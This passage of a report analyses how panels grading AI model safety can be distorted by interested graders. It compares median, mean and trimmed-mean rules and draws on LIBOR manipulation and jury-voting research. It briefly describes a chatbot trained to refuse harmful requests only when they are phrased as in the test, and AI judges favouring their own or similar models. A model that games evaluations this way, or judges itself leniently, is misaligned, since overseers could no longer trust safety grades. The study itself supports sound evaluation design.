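| A firm that sells training data and also evaluates models | High for its customers' models | Whatever its customers want |
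| A rival developer | Low | Usually high |

A high capability score can work against a developer. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), developers may respond to one by making the model refuse certain tasks for the general public, and they may postpone a release if a model misbehaves in tests. The same company can therefore have reason to inflate safety grades and deflate capability grades. An organiser who looks only for suspiciously high grades will miss the capability grades that are too low.

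Developers don't always want a low score, however. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that alarming results can be good publicity for a developer. A finding that a model can scheme suggests the model is powerful, which suits a company claiming to be close to human-level AI. Developers can promote such findings by choosing whom to give access to and which results to feature when they release a model. If a very low score avoids the expense of safeguards and a very high one impresses investors, a middling score may be the worst for a developer. Its preference would then have two peaks, and it may be a more realistic example of such a grader than the evaluator who wants any headline.

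Abdu and Jacobs (2026), writing in the *Yale Journal of Law & Technology*, say that the companies that create and sell AI are also central to designing its evaluations, and that one evaluation may serve as marketing, as a tool of governance and as evidence for or against regulation. A developer may not know which grade it wants until it knows which of these uses will matter most.

**Evaluators who depend on developers.** Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, describe how an outside organisation that needs steady work from AI companies could have a reason to produce favourable assessments, because it wants to keep its customers. This pressure can exist even if nobody asks for a particular grade.

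According to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of California's state assembly, pointed out that supposedly independent evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose products they assess, which can create a conflict of interest. The article also reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws in September 2026, one on standards for the organisations that would employ AI evaluators and one creating a registry of evaluators.

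Demand for these evaluators is growing. In late September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a voluntary document that includes a pledge to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. NPR describes a "lopsided power dynamic" between evaluators and AI companies. Evaluators can't test a model without access to it, and the developer can refuse access where no law requires it. So even a nonprofit that takes no fees may risk losing access by giving a harsh grade.

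An auditor's leniency also matters more if companies can seek out lenient auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that overly flexible standards invite "opinion shopping by auditees and corner-cutting by auditors". Opinion shopping means looking for an auditor who will give the desired verdict, and it is one reason it matters who appoints the auditor.

**Evaluators who gain from alarm.** Publicity and some funders create the opposite pressure. Leicht observes that frightening results about what a new model can do attract media attention, which pushes evaluation organisations towards tests likely to produce such results. Evaluators gain little from being precise, because a headline about a model that misbehaves in 1% of tests attracts almost as much attention as one about a model that misbehaves in half of them.

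Many prominent evaluation organisations also share funders with policy groups that want governments to require evaluations. Leicht sees this as a visible conflict of interest, because those groups are in effect arguing for their sister organisations' future income. His example is Dan Hendrycks, who was involved in drafting a Californian AI safety bill, SB 1047, and also in Gray Swan, a company that sells evaluations. Leicht writes that the conflict was eventually resolved but arguably reduced political support for the bill. An organisation in this position gains when governments require more evaluations, whatever grade any one model gets, so it gains from a low grade only if alarm helps to persuade governments.

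Scale AI has sold training data to AI developers and published rankings of their models. A firm that does both has a commercial reason to favour its customers, and a good result for a model trained on its data advertises the data. The firm may also sincerely believe those models are better. If the same experts write the training answers and judge the test answers, they are likely to prefer a model that has learned to answer as they would.

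A developer stands to gain from a competitor's low grade, and it can help set that grade without sitting on a panel if its model is used as a judge. For example, if MLCommons chose Meta's or Google's safety filter as a judge for AILuminate, that company's model helps grade its competitors. Nothing suggests that either company biased its filter against the other.

### Interests built into the test

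So far, the graders with a stake have reported a different grade from the one they honestly held. They can also design the test to favor the grade they want, and then report the result honestly.

*Strategic Evaluation* (Laufer, Levy and colleagues, 2023) models this problem with three players. Society wants to know which subjects have some desirable property but can't check for itself, so it relies on an evaluator to design a test. The subject then spends a limited amount of effort trying to pass. The model treats the evaluator as self-interested too, whereas much earlier research treated evaluation as a game between the evaluator and the subject in which only the subject might cheat.

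They describe each subject by its *state*, a complete account of everything about it that might matter to an evaluation. Any state either has or lacks each of four features:

- Society wants subjects to be in it.
- The evaluator wants subjects to be in it.
- A subject in that state passes the test.
- The subject can reach it with the effort available.

This gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible combinations. For example, a developer can train a chatbot to refuse harmful requests only when they are worded as they are in the test. The chatbot passes, which suits the developer. If the evaluator mainly wants a satisfied customer, the result suits the evaluator too, and society is the only player that doesn't get what it wanted.

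Laufer and colleagues discuss university grade inflation as a case of this kind. When a university gives higher grades, students may feel better off, instructors may get better teaching evaluations and alumni may donate more. The students and the university both appear to gain, so neither has much reason to complain. Similarly, an evaluator and the developer paying for the evaluation could both gain from a lenient safety grade, while the people who rely on the grade have no part in the transaction.

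An evaluator on a panel who ran an undemanding test might sincerely believe that the evidence supports an 8. The evaluator then reports an honest 8, and the third premise holds, but the grade may still be too high. Laufer and colleagues leave the question of whether the evaluator behaved badly to a separate ethical analysis.

### From motive to misreporting

Most of the evidence about AI evaluators concerns their motives. Thurnherr and colleagues describe what financial dependence could lead evaluators to do. Leicht doesn't accuse any organisation of falsifying a result, and he puts much of the blame on the media, politics and commercial interests. Bauer-Kahan warns of a possible conflict. These are good reasons to doubt the third premise, but they don't show how often evaluators report grades they don't believe, or whether a particular grade is false.

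Readers often lack the information to judge a grader's motive. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 evaluation reports on advanced AI systems, published between 2023 and early 2025, and scored each from 0 to 2 on how thoroughly it disclosed various facts. The average score for disclosing how the auditors were chosen and paid was 0.15. Seventeen reports disclosed nothing, and three gave minimal information. All three came from developers describing their own models, while the reports from the outside evaluators METR and Apollo Research and from the UK government's AI Security Institute scored 0. These scores measure only disclosure, so a report that scored 0 may describe an excellent and impartial evaluation.

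Showing that a grader misreported is harder than showing a motive, because it requires evidence of what the grader believed, which could come from an internal message or an earlier draft with a different grade. A high grade from a paid evaluator doesn't show misreporting, since the model may deserve it.

Comparing evaluators would help. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes measuring inter-rater reliability, the extent to which auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. If auditors paid by a developer consistently gave higher grades than unpaid ones who saw the same material, that would be evidence that payment and grades are linked. It wouldn't prove that anyone lied, because the developer might have hired auditors who already thought well of its models.

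Disagreement between interested groups raises the same difficulty. In a Delphi study, participants answer questions separately, see a summary of the group's answers and answer again, usually over several rounds. The *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) describes Evals-consensus, an initiative using this method to build agreement on how to evaluate AI. The initiative draws on people from governance, policy, academia, industry and evaluation practice, and was still inviting participants that month.

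A study like Evals-consensus can map where laboratories, auditors and regulators disagree. If laboratories preferred lighter testing and auditors preferred more of it, each side's answers would match its interests. The answers could also be sincere, since people in laboratories see the cost of testing and auditors see what a hurried test misses. Evals-consensus registered its protocol in advance, which makes it harder to change the method to suit the answers but doesn't restrain the participants. Many Delphi studies summarise each round with a median, and a participant who wants a lenient standard has the same reason as any other inflator to report that wish.

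## How many interested graders a median withstands

One inflator has limited power over a median, because a report of 10 raises it no more than any other report above the middle. Several inflators together can raise it much more, and for a panel of any size we can calculate how many the median can withstand.

### Counting inflators

Take a panel of *n* = 2*m* + 1 graders, so that the median is the (*m* + 1)th-lowest report. Suppose that *b* of them are inflators who report the top of the scale, and that the rest report honestly. When the organiser puts the reports in order, the honest ones come first and the inflators fill the last *b* places. As long as at least *m* + 1 graders are honest, one of them occupies the middle place. The final grade is therefore

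- the (*m* + 1)th-lowest honest grade if *b* ≤ *m*, and
- the top of the scale if *b* > *m*.

A grading rule *withstands* a given number of interested graders if that many can't push the final grade outside the range of the honest grades. The median of seven grades withstands three graders who inflate their grades, or three who deflate them.

A median can withstand inflators and still change. In the table, the graders in the panel of seven become inflators one at a time, starting with the one who gave the lowest grade.

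| Inflators | Reports | Median | Mean | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3, 4, 4, 5, 6, 6, 7 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 4, 4, 5, 6, 6, 7, 10 | 6 | 6 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 4, 5, 6, 6, 7, 10, 10 | 6 | 6.86 | 6.8 |
| 3 | 5, 6, 6, 7, 10, 10, 10 | 7 | 7.71 | 7.8 |
| 4 | 6, 6, 7, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 8.43 | 8.6 |

With three inflators, the median is 7, the highest honest grade on the panel. This happens whenever *b* equals *m*, because the median is the (*m* + 1)th grade from the bottom and only *m* + 1 graders are honest. A reader who takes the median for a typical grader's view is then seeing the view of the most favourable honest grader.

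The fourth inflator raises the median by three points, more than the other three combined. No inflator in the table raises the mean by more than one point. Under median grading, a developer with three friendly graders on a panel of seven therefore has the strongest reason to look for a fourth.

The result also depends on which graders become inflators. If the highest graders do so first, the median stays at 5 for the first three and jumps to 10 with the fourth, while the mean rises to 5.43, 6, 6.57, and then 7.29. Short of a majority, a developer gains nothing under the median by winning over graders who already rate its model above the median.

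### Large panels

For a large panel it is easier to work with the share of inflators, β. Assume that inflators turn up at random, so that the remaining honest grades have the same distribution as before. The median is the grade with half of all reports below it. Honest reports make up only 1 − β of the total, so the median must have a fraction

0.5 ÷ (1 − β)

of the honest grades below it. With 20% inflators the fraction is 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 62.5%, and with 40% it is 83.3%. At 50% the median reaches the top of the scale.

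How this compares with the mean depends on the honest grades. Suppose they are normally distributed with an average of 6 and a standard deviation of 2, so that the top of the scale, 10, is two standard deviations above the average. The mean of all grades is then 6 + 4β.

| Share of inflators | Honest grades below the median | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| 10% | 55.6% | 6.28 | 6.40 |
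| 20% | 62.5% | 6.64 | 6.80 |
| 30% | 71.4% | 7.13 | 7.20 |
| 40% | 83.3% | 7.93 | 7.60 |
| 50% | 100% | 10.00 | 8.00 |

The median is closer than the mean to the honest average only when no more than about a third of graders inflate their grades, and then by at most about a sixth of a point. These figures were calculated for this report, and the calculation leaves out the few honest grades that a normal curve would put beyond the ends of the scale.

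The one-third limit depends on how the honest grades are distributed and how far their average is below the top of the scale. If the top is three standard deviations above the average, the median does better up to about 45% inflators. If the distance is about 1.2 standard deviations or less, the mean does better at every share of inflators. The mean also does better at every share if honest grades are spread evenly over the whole scale. With 20% inflators, such a panel has a median of 6.25 and a mean of 6.

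The mean is also less distorted when inflators exaggerate less. In the example with a normal distribution, suppose 30% of the graders are inflators but report 8 instead of 10. The median is still 7.13, because both scores are above it, but the mean falls from 7.2 to 6.6. The median works best when the inflators exaggerate heavily and the honest graders largely agree.

### Counting the graders who can move a grade

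Balinski and Laraki based an argument on the number of judges who can move the final grade. They started with the judges who can move it both up and down, since those judges have the most opportunity to manipulate it.

Their Theorem 4 shows that no grading method meeting their six conditions can rule out such two-way judges for every set of reports. A method can at best limit them to one, and only the order functions do so. On the panel of seven, the grader at 5 is the two-way judge under the median.

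Theorem 5 compares rules by their *manipulability*. This is the number of graders who can raise the grade plus the number who can lower it, for whichever set of reports makes that total largest. The mean scores 2*n*, the worst possible, because every grader may be able to move it both ways. Order functions score *n* + 1, and no other method meeting the conditions scores as low. On our panel of seven, the mean scores 14 and an order function scores 8. The trimmed mean scores 12, since only the two graders at the ends are limited to one direction.

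Every order function has the same score, since the *n* − *k* + 1 judges who can raise the grade and the *k* who can lower it always add up to *n* + 1. To choose among these rules, Balinski and Laraki brought in what judges want. Let λ be the probability that a judge wants to raise the grade, and 1 − λ the probability that the judge wants to lower it. The chance that a judge picked at random both wants to move the grade in some direction and can do so is

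[λ × (number who can raise it) + (1 − λ) × (number who can lower it)] ÷ *n*.

Their measure, *effective manipulability*, takes the worst case over all sets of reports and all values of λ. The worst λ is always 0 or 1, so the *k*th order function scores the larger of *k* and *n* − *k* + 1, divided by *n*. With seven judges, the median therefore scores 4 in 7 and the third-lowest report scores 5 in 7. Theorem 11 singles out the median on this measure. When the number of judges is even, the theorem allows any rule that depends only on the middle two reports.

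The theorem also describes these rules as the ones that give the same answer after the organiser repeatedly drops the highest and lowest reports until only the middle is left. Balinski and Laraki took this idea from Galton, who didn't want to give cranks power "in proportion to their crankiness".

### When the organiser knows which way the bias runs

Taking the worst case over λ makes sense if the organiser has no idea whether judges will want to push a grade up or down, but an organiser of AI safety grades can often tell which is more likely. If developers pay the evaluators, the more likely danger is a safety grade that is too high.

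If λ is 1, everyone who wants to move the grade wants to raise it. The score of the *k*th-highest report is then (*n* − *k* + 1) ÷ *n*, which is smallest when *k* = *n*. With seven graders, the lowest report scores 1/7 and the median scores 4/7, so the lowest report is better by Balinski and Laraki's own measure.

Suppose a rule takes the *k*th-highest of *n* reports as the grade. Inflators fill the top places, so the result is still an honest grade if there are at most *k* − 1 of them. Deflators fill the bottom places, and the rule withstands at most *n* − *k* of those. The two limits add up to *n* − 1, so an organiser can protect against one more inflator only by protecting against one fewer deflator.

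| Final grade | Inflators withstood | Deflators withstood | All honest | Three lowest graders inflate | Grader at 7 deflates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median (4th highest) | 3 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| 5th highest | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 6th highest | 5 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Lowest | 6 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 0 |

Taking a report ranked below the median keeps the rule strategy-proof, but it makes honest panels look harsher. Our panel's grade drops from 5 to 4 if we take the fifth-highest report, although no grader has changed their mind. An organiser can allow for this by explaining the rule and adjusting any cut-offs.

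The greater problem with using the lowest report is that one deflator, who gains from alarm or works for a rival developer, can give any model a 0. For a panel of seven, the fifth-highest report is a more moderate choice. If two of the seven are inflators and none are deflators, it equals the median of the five honest grades. An organiser who knew which two were inflators could leave them out, but using a report ranked below the median doesn't require identifying them.

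If a panel has *b* inflators and *d* deflators within the rule's limits, the final grade is the (*k* − *b*)th-highest honest grade. Under the median, one inflator and one deflator on a panel of seven therefore cancel out, and the final grade is the median of the other five grades. For a dangerous-capability score, which developers usually want to be low, the organiser would move to a higher-ranked grade instead of a lower-ranked one.

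### How far one grader can move the grade

Balinski and Laraki's count of graders who can move a grade treats someone who can move it by a tenth of a point the same as someone who can move it by seven points. If five graders report 1, 1, 2, 9 and 9, the median is 2, and the middle grader can raise it to 9 by reporting 9 or more. The mean is 4.4, and the same grader can raise it only to 6, by reporting 10. The median does better than the mean on Balinski and Laraki's count, but in this example it lets one grader set the result anywhere from 1 to 9.

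In a doctoral dissertation, *Monotonicity and Manipulability of Ordinal and Cardinal Social Choice Functions*, Jennings (2010) measured the largest change in the result that one grader can cause by switching from the bottom of the scale to the top, whatever the others report. Balinski and Laraki both sat on the dissertation committee.

Under any sensible rule, there are cases where one grader can move the final grade by at least 1/*n* of the scale. If all *n* graders start at the bottom and switch to the top one at a time, the final grade must also go from the bottom to the top, so at least one switch moves it by 1/*n* of the scale or more. The mean achieves this minimum because every switch moves it by exactly 1/*n*. Under an order function, one switch moves the final grade across the entire scale and the others don't change it.

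Jennings then showed (Theorem 20) that only one strategy-proof rule reaches the minimum for every panel size. He calls it the *linear median*, and it is the member of Moulin's family whose phantoms are evenly spaced. For five graders, the phantoms are at 2, 4, 6 and 8. If the graders report 1, 1, 2, 9 and 9, the linear median is 4, and the middle grader can raise it no higher than 6.

The linear median resists inflation well on the panel of seven. As the four lowest graders become inflators in turn, it rises from 5 to 5.71, 6, 6 and finally 7, while the ordinary median ends at 10. Its weakness is that the phantoms pull the result towards the middle of the scale even when every grader is honest. Seven honest grades of 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 3 have a median of 2 but a linear median of 2.86, which makes a dangerous model look safer.

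Minimising each grader's influence isn't a sound aim by itself, either. Jennings also looked for the strategy-proof rule that minimises the average effect of one grader, rather than the largest. That rule puts every phantom at the median of the distribution from which grades come. Interested graders have little influence under this rule because all graders do, including those whose grades reflect the evidence.

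### Polarised panels

The middle grader has so much power over the median of 1, 1, 2, 9 and 9 because the other four graders are split between 1 and 9. Jennings points out that if every grader reports one end of the scale or the other, any order function must return an extreme grade. Three reports of 0 and four of 10 have a median of 10. If one grader switches from 10 to 0, the median drops to 0. The mean and the linear median both drop from 5.71 to 4.29, so a reader can tell that the panel is split.

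The same thing happened on a larger scale in a 2011 opinion poll, in which the French firm OpinionWay asked about a thousand people to give twelve possible presidential candidates one of seven grades. More than half gave Marine Le Pen the lowest grade, but the rest spread their grades over the other six, and 68 people gave her the highest. She came last by median and seventh by mean. Smith, who advocates voting by averages, reports these figures on the web page *On Balinski & Laraki's "majority judgment" median-based range-like voting scheme* and argues that her supporters were sincere, because people trying to manipulate the result would have given her only top grades.

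A safety panel could split in the same way. Graders who think a model's safeguards work might report 8 or 9, and those who think a known attack defeats them might report 1 or 2. A single appointment could then decide which group is larger, and therefore whether the median grade is high or low.

Smith accepts that the median does better than the mean when honest grades are close together. In one of his examples, nearly everyone honestly scores one candidate near 61 and another near 55 on a scale from 0 to 99. A quarter of the voters then give the first candidate 0 and the second 99. The medians move only to about 60 and 56, so the first candidate still wins, whereas the means would put the second well ahead. Smith thinks that the honest grades of figure skating judges may be this close together, but that those of voters in large elections are not.

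He also built a model in which honest scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and half the voters prefer candidate A to candidate B. A fraction *F* of A's supporters exaggerate, giving A a 1 and B a 0, and everyone else is honest. A's scores become

median = (1 − √(1 − *F*)) ÷ *F*  and  mean = (3 + *F*) ÷ 6.

Without exaggeration, the median and the mean are both 0.5. If all of A's supporters exaggerate, the median rises to 1 and the mean to 0.67. The median is less distorted than the mean, by at most 0.006, while *F*, the share of A's supporters who exaggerate, is below about 46% (23% of all voters). Above that, the mean is less distorted.

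Smith also reports a result that counts against his own position. Jameson Quinn, a critic of Smith's model, devised a more general version in which the median has exactly twice the mean's resistance to one-sided exaggeration, except in the special case Smith had started with. Smith counters with a straw poll at the 2015 Republican Liberty Caucus, the only real poll he knows of in which an organised group is known to have exaggerated on a large scale. He writes that the average resisted the exaggeration fairly well there and the median did not.

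The disagreement is mostly about how graders' honest views are distributed. An organiser can partly check this by looking at past grades on similar models, but a published average alone isn't enough to settle the disagreement.

### Evidence from LIBOR

Banks provide the best-documented case of interested graders and a trimmed mean. A panel of banks set LIBOR (the London Interbank Offered Rate), a benchmark interest rate, by reporting each business day what it would cost them to borrow from other banks. Euribor is the euro counterpart. Contracts worth hundreds of trillions of dollars were tied to such rates, and the reporting banks held many of those contracts. In September 2008, Deutsche Bank calculated that it could gain or lose 68 million euros if a rate moved by one basis point, a hundredth of a percentage point.

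Eisl, Jankowitsch and Subrahmanyam (2012), in *Are Interest Rate Fixings Fixed?*, studied how much a dishonest bank could have gained from these panels, using the banks' daily reports for three benchmarks for three-month loans from January 2005 to June 2012. At the end of that period, the panels had 7 banks for Australian dollar LIBOR, 18 for US dollar LIBOR and 43 for Euribor. LIBOR dropped roughly the highest and lowest quarter of the reports and averaged the rest. Euribor did the same with the highest and lowest 15%.

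For each day, the researchers calculated how far the benchmark would have moved if the lowest one, two or three reports had matched the highest. These simulations show what banks could have done and don't identify anyone who did it.

Their example for June 29, 2012 shows why trimming isn't enough. The seven Australian dollar reports were 3.90, 3.99, 4.00, 4.00, 4.01, 4.02 and 4.03%. Without the lowest and highest, the average was 4.004%. If the bank at 3.90 had reported 4.03 instead, the organiser would have dropped the 3.99 and one 4.03, and counted the other 4.03. The average would have risen by 0.8 basis points, to 4.012%. On that day the median would have moved slightly further, from 4.00% to 4.01%.

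Over the whole period, the average movements in basis points were as follows.

| Benchmark (banks in June 2012) | Dishonest banks | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian dollar LIBOR (7) | 1 | 1.46 | 1.13 | 0.98 |
| Australian dollar LIBOR (7) | 3 | 3.28 | 3.47 | 3.82 |
| US dollar LIBOR (18) | 1 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| US dollar LIBOR (18) | 3 | 1.88 | 1.50 | 1.14 |
| Euribor (43) | 1 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
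| Euribor (43) | 3 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.27 |

Eisl and colleagues summarise the median's advantage over the trimmed mean as a reduction of about one third, but individual results vary widely. The reduction is about half for Euribor and only 13% for a single bank on the Australian dollar panel, which had just eight members for most of the period. When three banks on that panel collude, the median becomes the worst rule in the table and the plain mean the best.

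On our invented panel of seven, three inflators did less damage to the median than to the mean. The simulation differs because its colluding banks exaggerate less, only copying the highest report already on the panel. If our three inflators reported 7 instead of 10, the median would still be 7, but the mean would be 6.43. Banks had a reason for such restraint, since an absurd rate would have drawn attention, and professional evaluators have a similar reason.

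Manipulation could move the rate further when the banks disagreed more. Before July 2007, three banks could have moved the Australian dollar rate by 1.25 basis points on average under the trimmed mean. During the financial crisis that followed, when reports were much further apart, they could have moved it by 4.58 basis points. Experts may disagree just as widely about a new kind of AI system, and a developer may also care most about the grade when the system is new.

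Enlarging the panel gave more protection than switching to the median. One bank could move Euribor, which had a larger panel and used a trimmed mean, by 0.17 basis points, less than it could move either LIBOR rate under the median. Adding banks to LIBOR would have been awkward because each bank reported its own borrowing costs, and a larger panel would have mixed very different banks. Euribor banks all reported on the same hypothetical borrower. Members of a safety panel likewise all grade the same model, so the main obstacles to enlarging the panel are money and the supply of qualified people.

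The daily reports were of little use for catching manipulators. Most banks on the two LIBOR panels submitted rates within the counted range on only about half of the days, and their rates often moved from one side of that range to the other. Honest differences in credit and cash could explain these movements as well as fraud could. Investigators built their cases on messages between traders and the staff who submitted the rates. *The Manipulation Potential of Libor and Euribor* (2017), the published version of the study, also concludes that other ways of calculating the rates could significantly reduce the effect of manipulation.

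In a 2017 working paper, Nuria Boot of the German Institute for Economic Research in Berlin and Timo Klein and Maarten Pieter Schinkel of the University of Amsterdam disputed the view of many observers that a few rogue traders were responsible and that large groups of banks could not have colluded for long. Those observers doubted that collusion could last because a bank that gains from a high rate one week may gain from a low one the next. According to the University of Amsterdam, the three researchers show how a cartel could last if its members used inside information to adjust their holdings in advance, which would keep their interests in the rate from diverging too much. When their interests diverged anyway, the banks would go back to reporting more or less honestly for a while.

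The paper describes how a cartel could work but doesn't prove that one existed. Still, it undermines the assumption that the number of graders inflating a median is fixed. Three graders on a panel of seven who share an interest can try to give a fourth the same interest. The researchers concluded that the benchmarks would remain open to collusion even after the reforms then planned. They also suggested that unusual volatility in the rates could be a sign of collusion, but this approach needs a long series of reports, which a safety panel that meets twice a year would take decades to produce.

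### Biases that all graders share

The analysis so far assumes that some graders are honest and unbiased, so that a good rule can pick a grade from among theirs. If a bias affects the whole panel, there are no unbiased grades to pick.

Suppose every grader sees the same flattering demonstration and raises their grade halfway to 10. Grades of 3, 4, 4, 5, 6, 6 and 7 become 6.5, 7, 7, 7.5, 8, 8 and 8.5. The median, like the lowest and highest grades, also moves halfway to 10, from 5 to 7.5. A shared bias changes the median in the same way it changes each grade, provided it keeps the grades in the same order.

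Balinski and Laraki proved this property and counted it in favour of order functions. Their Theorem 8 concerns a change of grading language, such as converting French school marks to Danish ones. If a conversion keeps grades in order, the final grade should be the same whether the organiser converts the reports first or the result afterwards. Only order functions guarantee this for every such conversion. A shared bias acts on the grades just as a conversion does, so an order function passes it on to the final grade.

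Most biases are only partly shared. Each grader's error is *s* + *e*, where *s* is common to the panel and *e* is the grader's own. If all the graders would agree without these errors, the error in the median is *s* plus the median of the seven values of *e*. Adding graders makes the individual errors cancel but does not change *s*.

For the mean, a standard formula shows how quickly extra graders lose their value. If the errors of any two graders have a correlation of ρ, then *n* graders are only as accurate as

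*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, seven graders are worth 1.75 independent graders and a hundred are worth 1.98.

AI judges are especially prone to making the same errors, since developers train many of them on overlapping data. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company tended to make similar errors, but so did larger and more accurate models from different companies. An organiser who picks the seven best models as judges may therefore get fewer than seven independent judgements.

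AI judges can also favour particular systems. They tend to score their own answers too generously, a bias called *self-preference*. Goel and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that judges also favour models similar to themselves. Such a judge has nothing to gain from the result, but its score can move the final grade just as an interested grader's inflated score would.

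Suppose that the four lowest graders on the panel of seven are AI models related to the system they are grading, and that each adds 3 points. Their reports rise from 3, 4, 4 and 5 to 6, 7, 7 and 8. The median rises from 5 to 7, and the mean rises from 5 to 6.71. Neither trimming nor taking the median removes the bias, because none of the reports looks extreme and the four biased graders are a majority.

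AILuminate's relative ratio cancels much of its judging models' excess strictness, but it would cancel self-preference only if the judges were as generous to the reference system as to the tested system. If the judges resembled the tested system more than the reference, they would count too few of the tested system's answers as violations, and its grade would be too high.

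## Graders with partial evidence or a stake in their own reported grade

Graders who have seen different evidence may each know something that would change the others' minds. This problem differs from a shared bias, which leads all the graders to make the same mistake. The fourth premise, that a grader's honest grade does not depend on what the other graders know, does not account for differences in evidence.

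### Wishes and readings

The theorem on the median assumes that each report states a preference. If seven neighbours vote on the size of a park, one who wants a small park has no reason to change their mind on learning that the others want a bigger one. A safety grade is more like a measurement. The model has some true level of safety, each grader has a noisy reading of it, and a grader who learns that six colleagues got much lower readings should probably lower their own grade.

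Economists call the neighbours' case *private values* and the thermometer case *common values*. Gershkov, Kleiner and colleagues (2022), in *Voting with Interdependent Values*, use a formula that covers both and everything in between:

preferred result = γ × (own reading) + (1 − γ) × (average of the others' readings)

When γ is 1, each person considers only their own reading, as with the park. When γ is 1 divided by the number of people, everyone weights all the readings equally and wants the same result. When γ is in between, graders give their colleagues' readings some weight but give their own more.

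### Reasoning from the decisive case

Suppose three graders each run different tests on a model and get a reading from 0 to 10, with every value equally likely. The true grade is the average of the three readings. All three graders care only about getting the final grade as close to the true one as possible. They report without talking to each other, and the organiser takes the median.

A grader with a reading of 8 expects the other two readings to average 5, so this grader's honest grade is (8 + 5 + 5) ÷ 3 = 6.

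However, the grader's report sets the final grade only when it is the middle of the three. One colleague's reading is then below 8, and averages 4, while the other's is above 8, and averages 9. The best estimate is therefore (8 + 4 + 9) ÷ 3 = 7. In every other case, a small change to the report does not affect the final grade, so the grader can ignore those cases and report 7.

| Own reading | Honest grade | Report in equilibrium |
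|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 8 | 6 | 7 |

Gershkov and colleagues credit this equilibrium to Grüner and Kiel, whose *Collective Decisions with Interdependent Valuations* (2001) compared the mean and the median for committees such as the council of the European Central Bank. Honest reporting is not an equilibrium here, because if the other two graders reported their honest grades, the grader with a reading of 8 would do best to report 6.67 or more.

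The misreporting makes the final grade more accurate. Its root-mean-square error is about 0.75 points in equilibrium, compared with 1.05 if everyone reports honestly. But an organiser who took the reports for honest grades would think the graders' beliefs were twice as far apart as they are. The graders also have to understand how their colleagues will reason, which is hard for a panel that meets twice a year.

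### What juries have in common with safety panels

Economists first worked out this problem for juries. The Condorcet jury theorem says that a majority is more likely than any one member to pick the better of two options. Most proofs assume sincere voting, in which each juror votes for what their own evidence suggests. *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Austen-Smith and Banks, 1996) showed that this assumption can fail even when all jurors want the same thing. In the paper's model, sincere voting by everyone is not a Nash equilibrium.

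Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, applied the same reasoning to unanimous verdicts. A juror's vote to acquit matters only if all the others vote to convict, in which case the defendant is probably guilty. A juror with doubts may therefore vote to convict, which Feddersen described to Kellogg Insight in *Judging the Jury Vote* as "effectively delegating the group's decision from me, with my limited information, to the group". When many jurors reason this way, requiring unanimity can produce high rates of both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals, and a larger jury may convict more innocent people.

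A safety panel that passes a model only if every grader passes it is taking the lowest report on a pass-or-fail scale. This rule gives the best protection against graders who inflate their reports.

Suppose half of all models are dangerous, each grader's test is right 70% of the time, and both kinds of error are equally bad. With seven graders, a grader whose test result is "fail" can reason that their vote matters only if the other six pass the model. If those six are voting sincerely, the model is then almost 99% likely to be safe. In equilibrium, not all graders with a failing result vote to pass the model, but 70% do.

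| Rule and behaviour | Dangerous model passes | Safe model fails |
|---|---|---|
| All 7 must pass it, sincere votes | 0.02% | 91.8% |
| All 3 must pass it, strategic votes | 14.1% | 49.9% |
| All 7 must pass it, strategic votes | 19.2% | 48.3% |
| Majority of 7 | 12.6% | 12.6% |

On this scale, the median grade is the majority vote, and sincere voting is an equilibrium here. A grader's vote changes the result only when the other six split three to three, and an even split gives no evidence about whether the model is safe. This depends on tests being equally reliable for safe and dangerous models. Acharya and Meirowitz (2014), in *Sincere Voting in Large Elections*, describe this as a knife-edge case in the standard model with many voters. Safety tests rarely fit it, because a successful attack is much stronger evidence than a failed one.

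*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) tested a similar problem in a laboratory with groups of three or six people. Under a unanimity rule, a large fraction voted for the equivalent of conviction although their own evidence pointed to innocence. The theory explained individual votes well but predicted group decisions less well.

### When the average does better

In the example with three readings, the median uses the value of the middle report and only the order of the other two, while the mean uses all three values. If the final grade is the mean and all the graders want it to match the true grade, they can each report their raw reading, and the final grade is exactly right. None of them can improve on that, so reporting raw readings is an equilibrium.

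When the final grade is the mean, graders who trust their own evidence more than their colleagues' have a reason to exaggerate. With γ at one half, a grader with a reading of 8 wants a final grade of 6.5 and expects the other two reports to average 5. This grader reports 9.5 to bring the mean to 6.5.

*Continuous decisions by a committee* (Rosar, 2015) compares the average and the median in this kind of setting, judging them by the graders' total satisfaction. Rosar found that the average does better if readings are spread evenly over their range and the organiser chooses the best possible set of permitted reports. This holds for any number of graders and any degree of dependence between their preferences. With many graders, it also holds for a general class of other distributions of readings.

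The condition about permitted reports matters because, in the three-grader example, the organiser can limit exaggeration under the mean by shortening the scale. The table shows the root-mean-square distance between the final grade and the average of all three readings when graders are strategic.

| Weight on own reading (γ) | Mean, full scale | Mean, shortened scale | Median, full scale |
|---|---|---|---|
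| 1/3 | 0 | 0 (no shortening needed) | 0.75 |
| 1/2 | 0.56 | 0.42 (1.25 to 8.75) | 0.77 |
| 2/3 | 0.83 | 0.56 (1.67 to 8.33) | 0.83 |
| 1 | 1.11 | 0.67 (2 to 8) | 1.05 |

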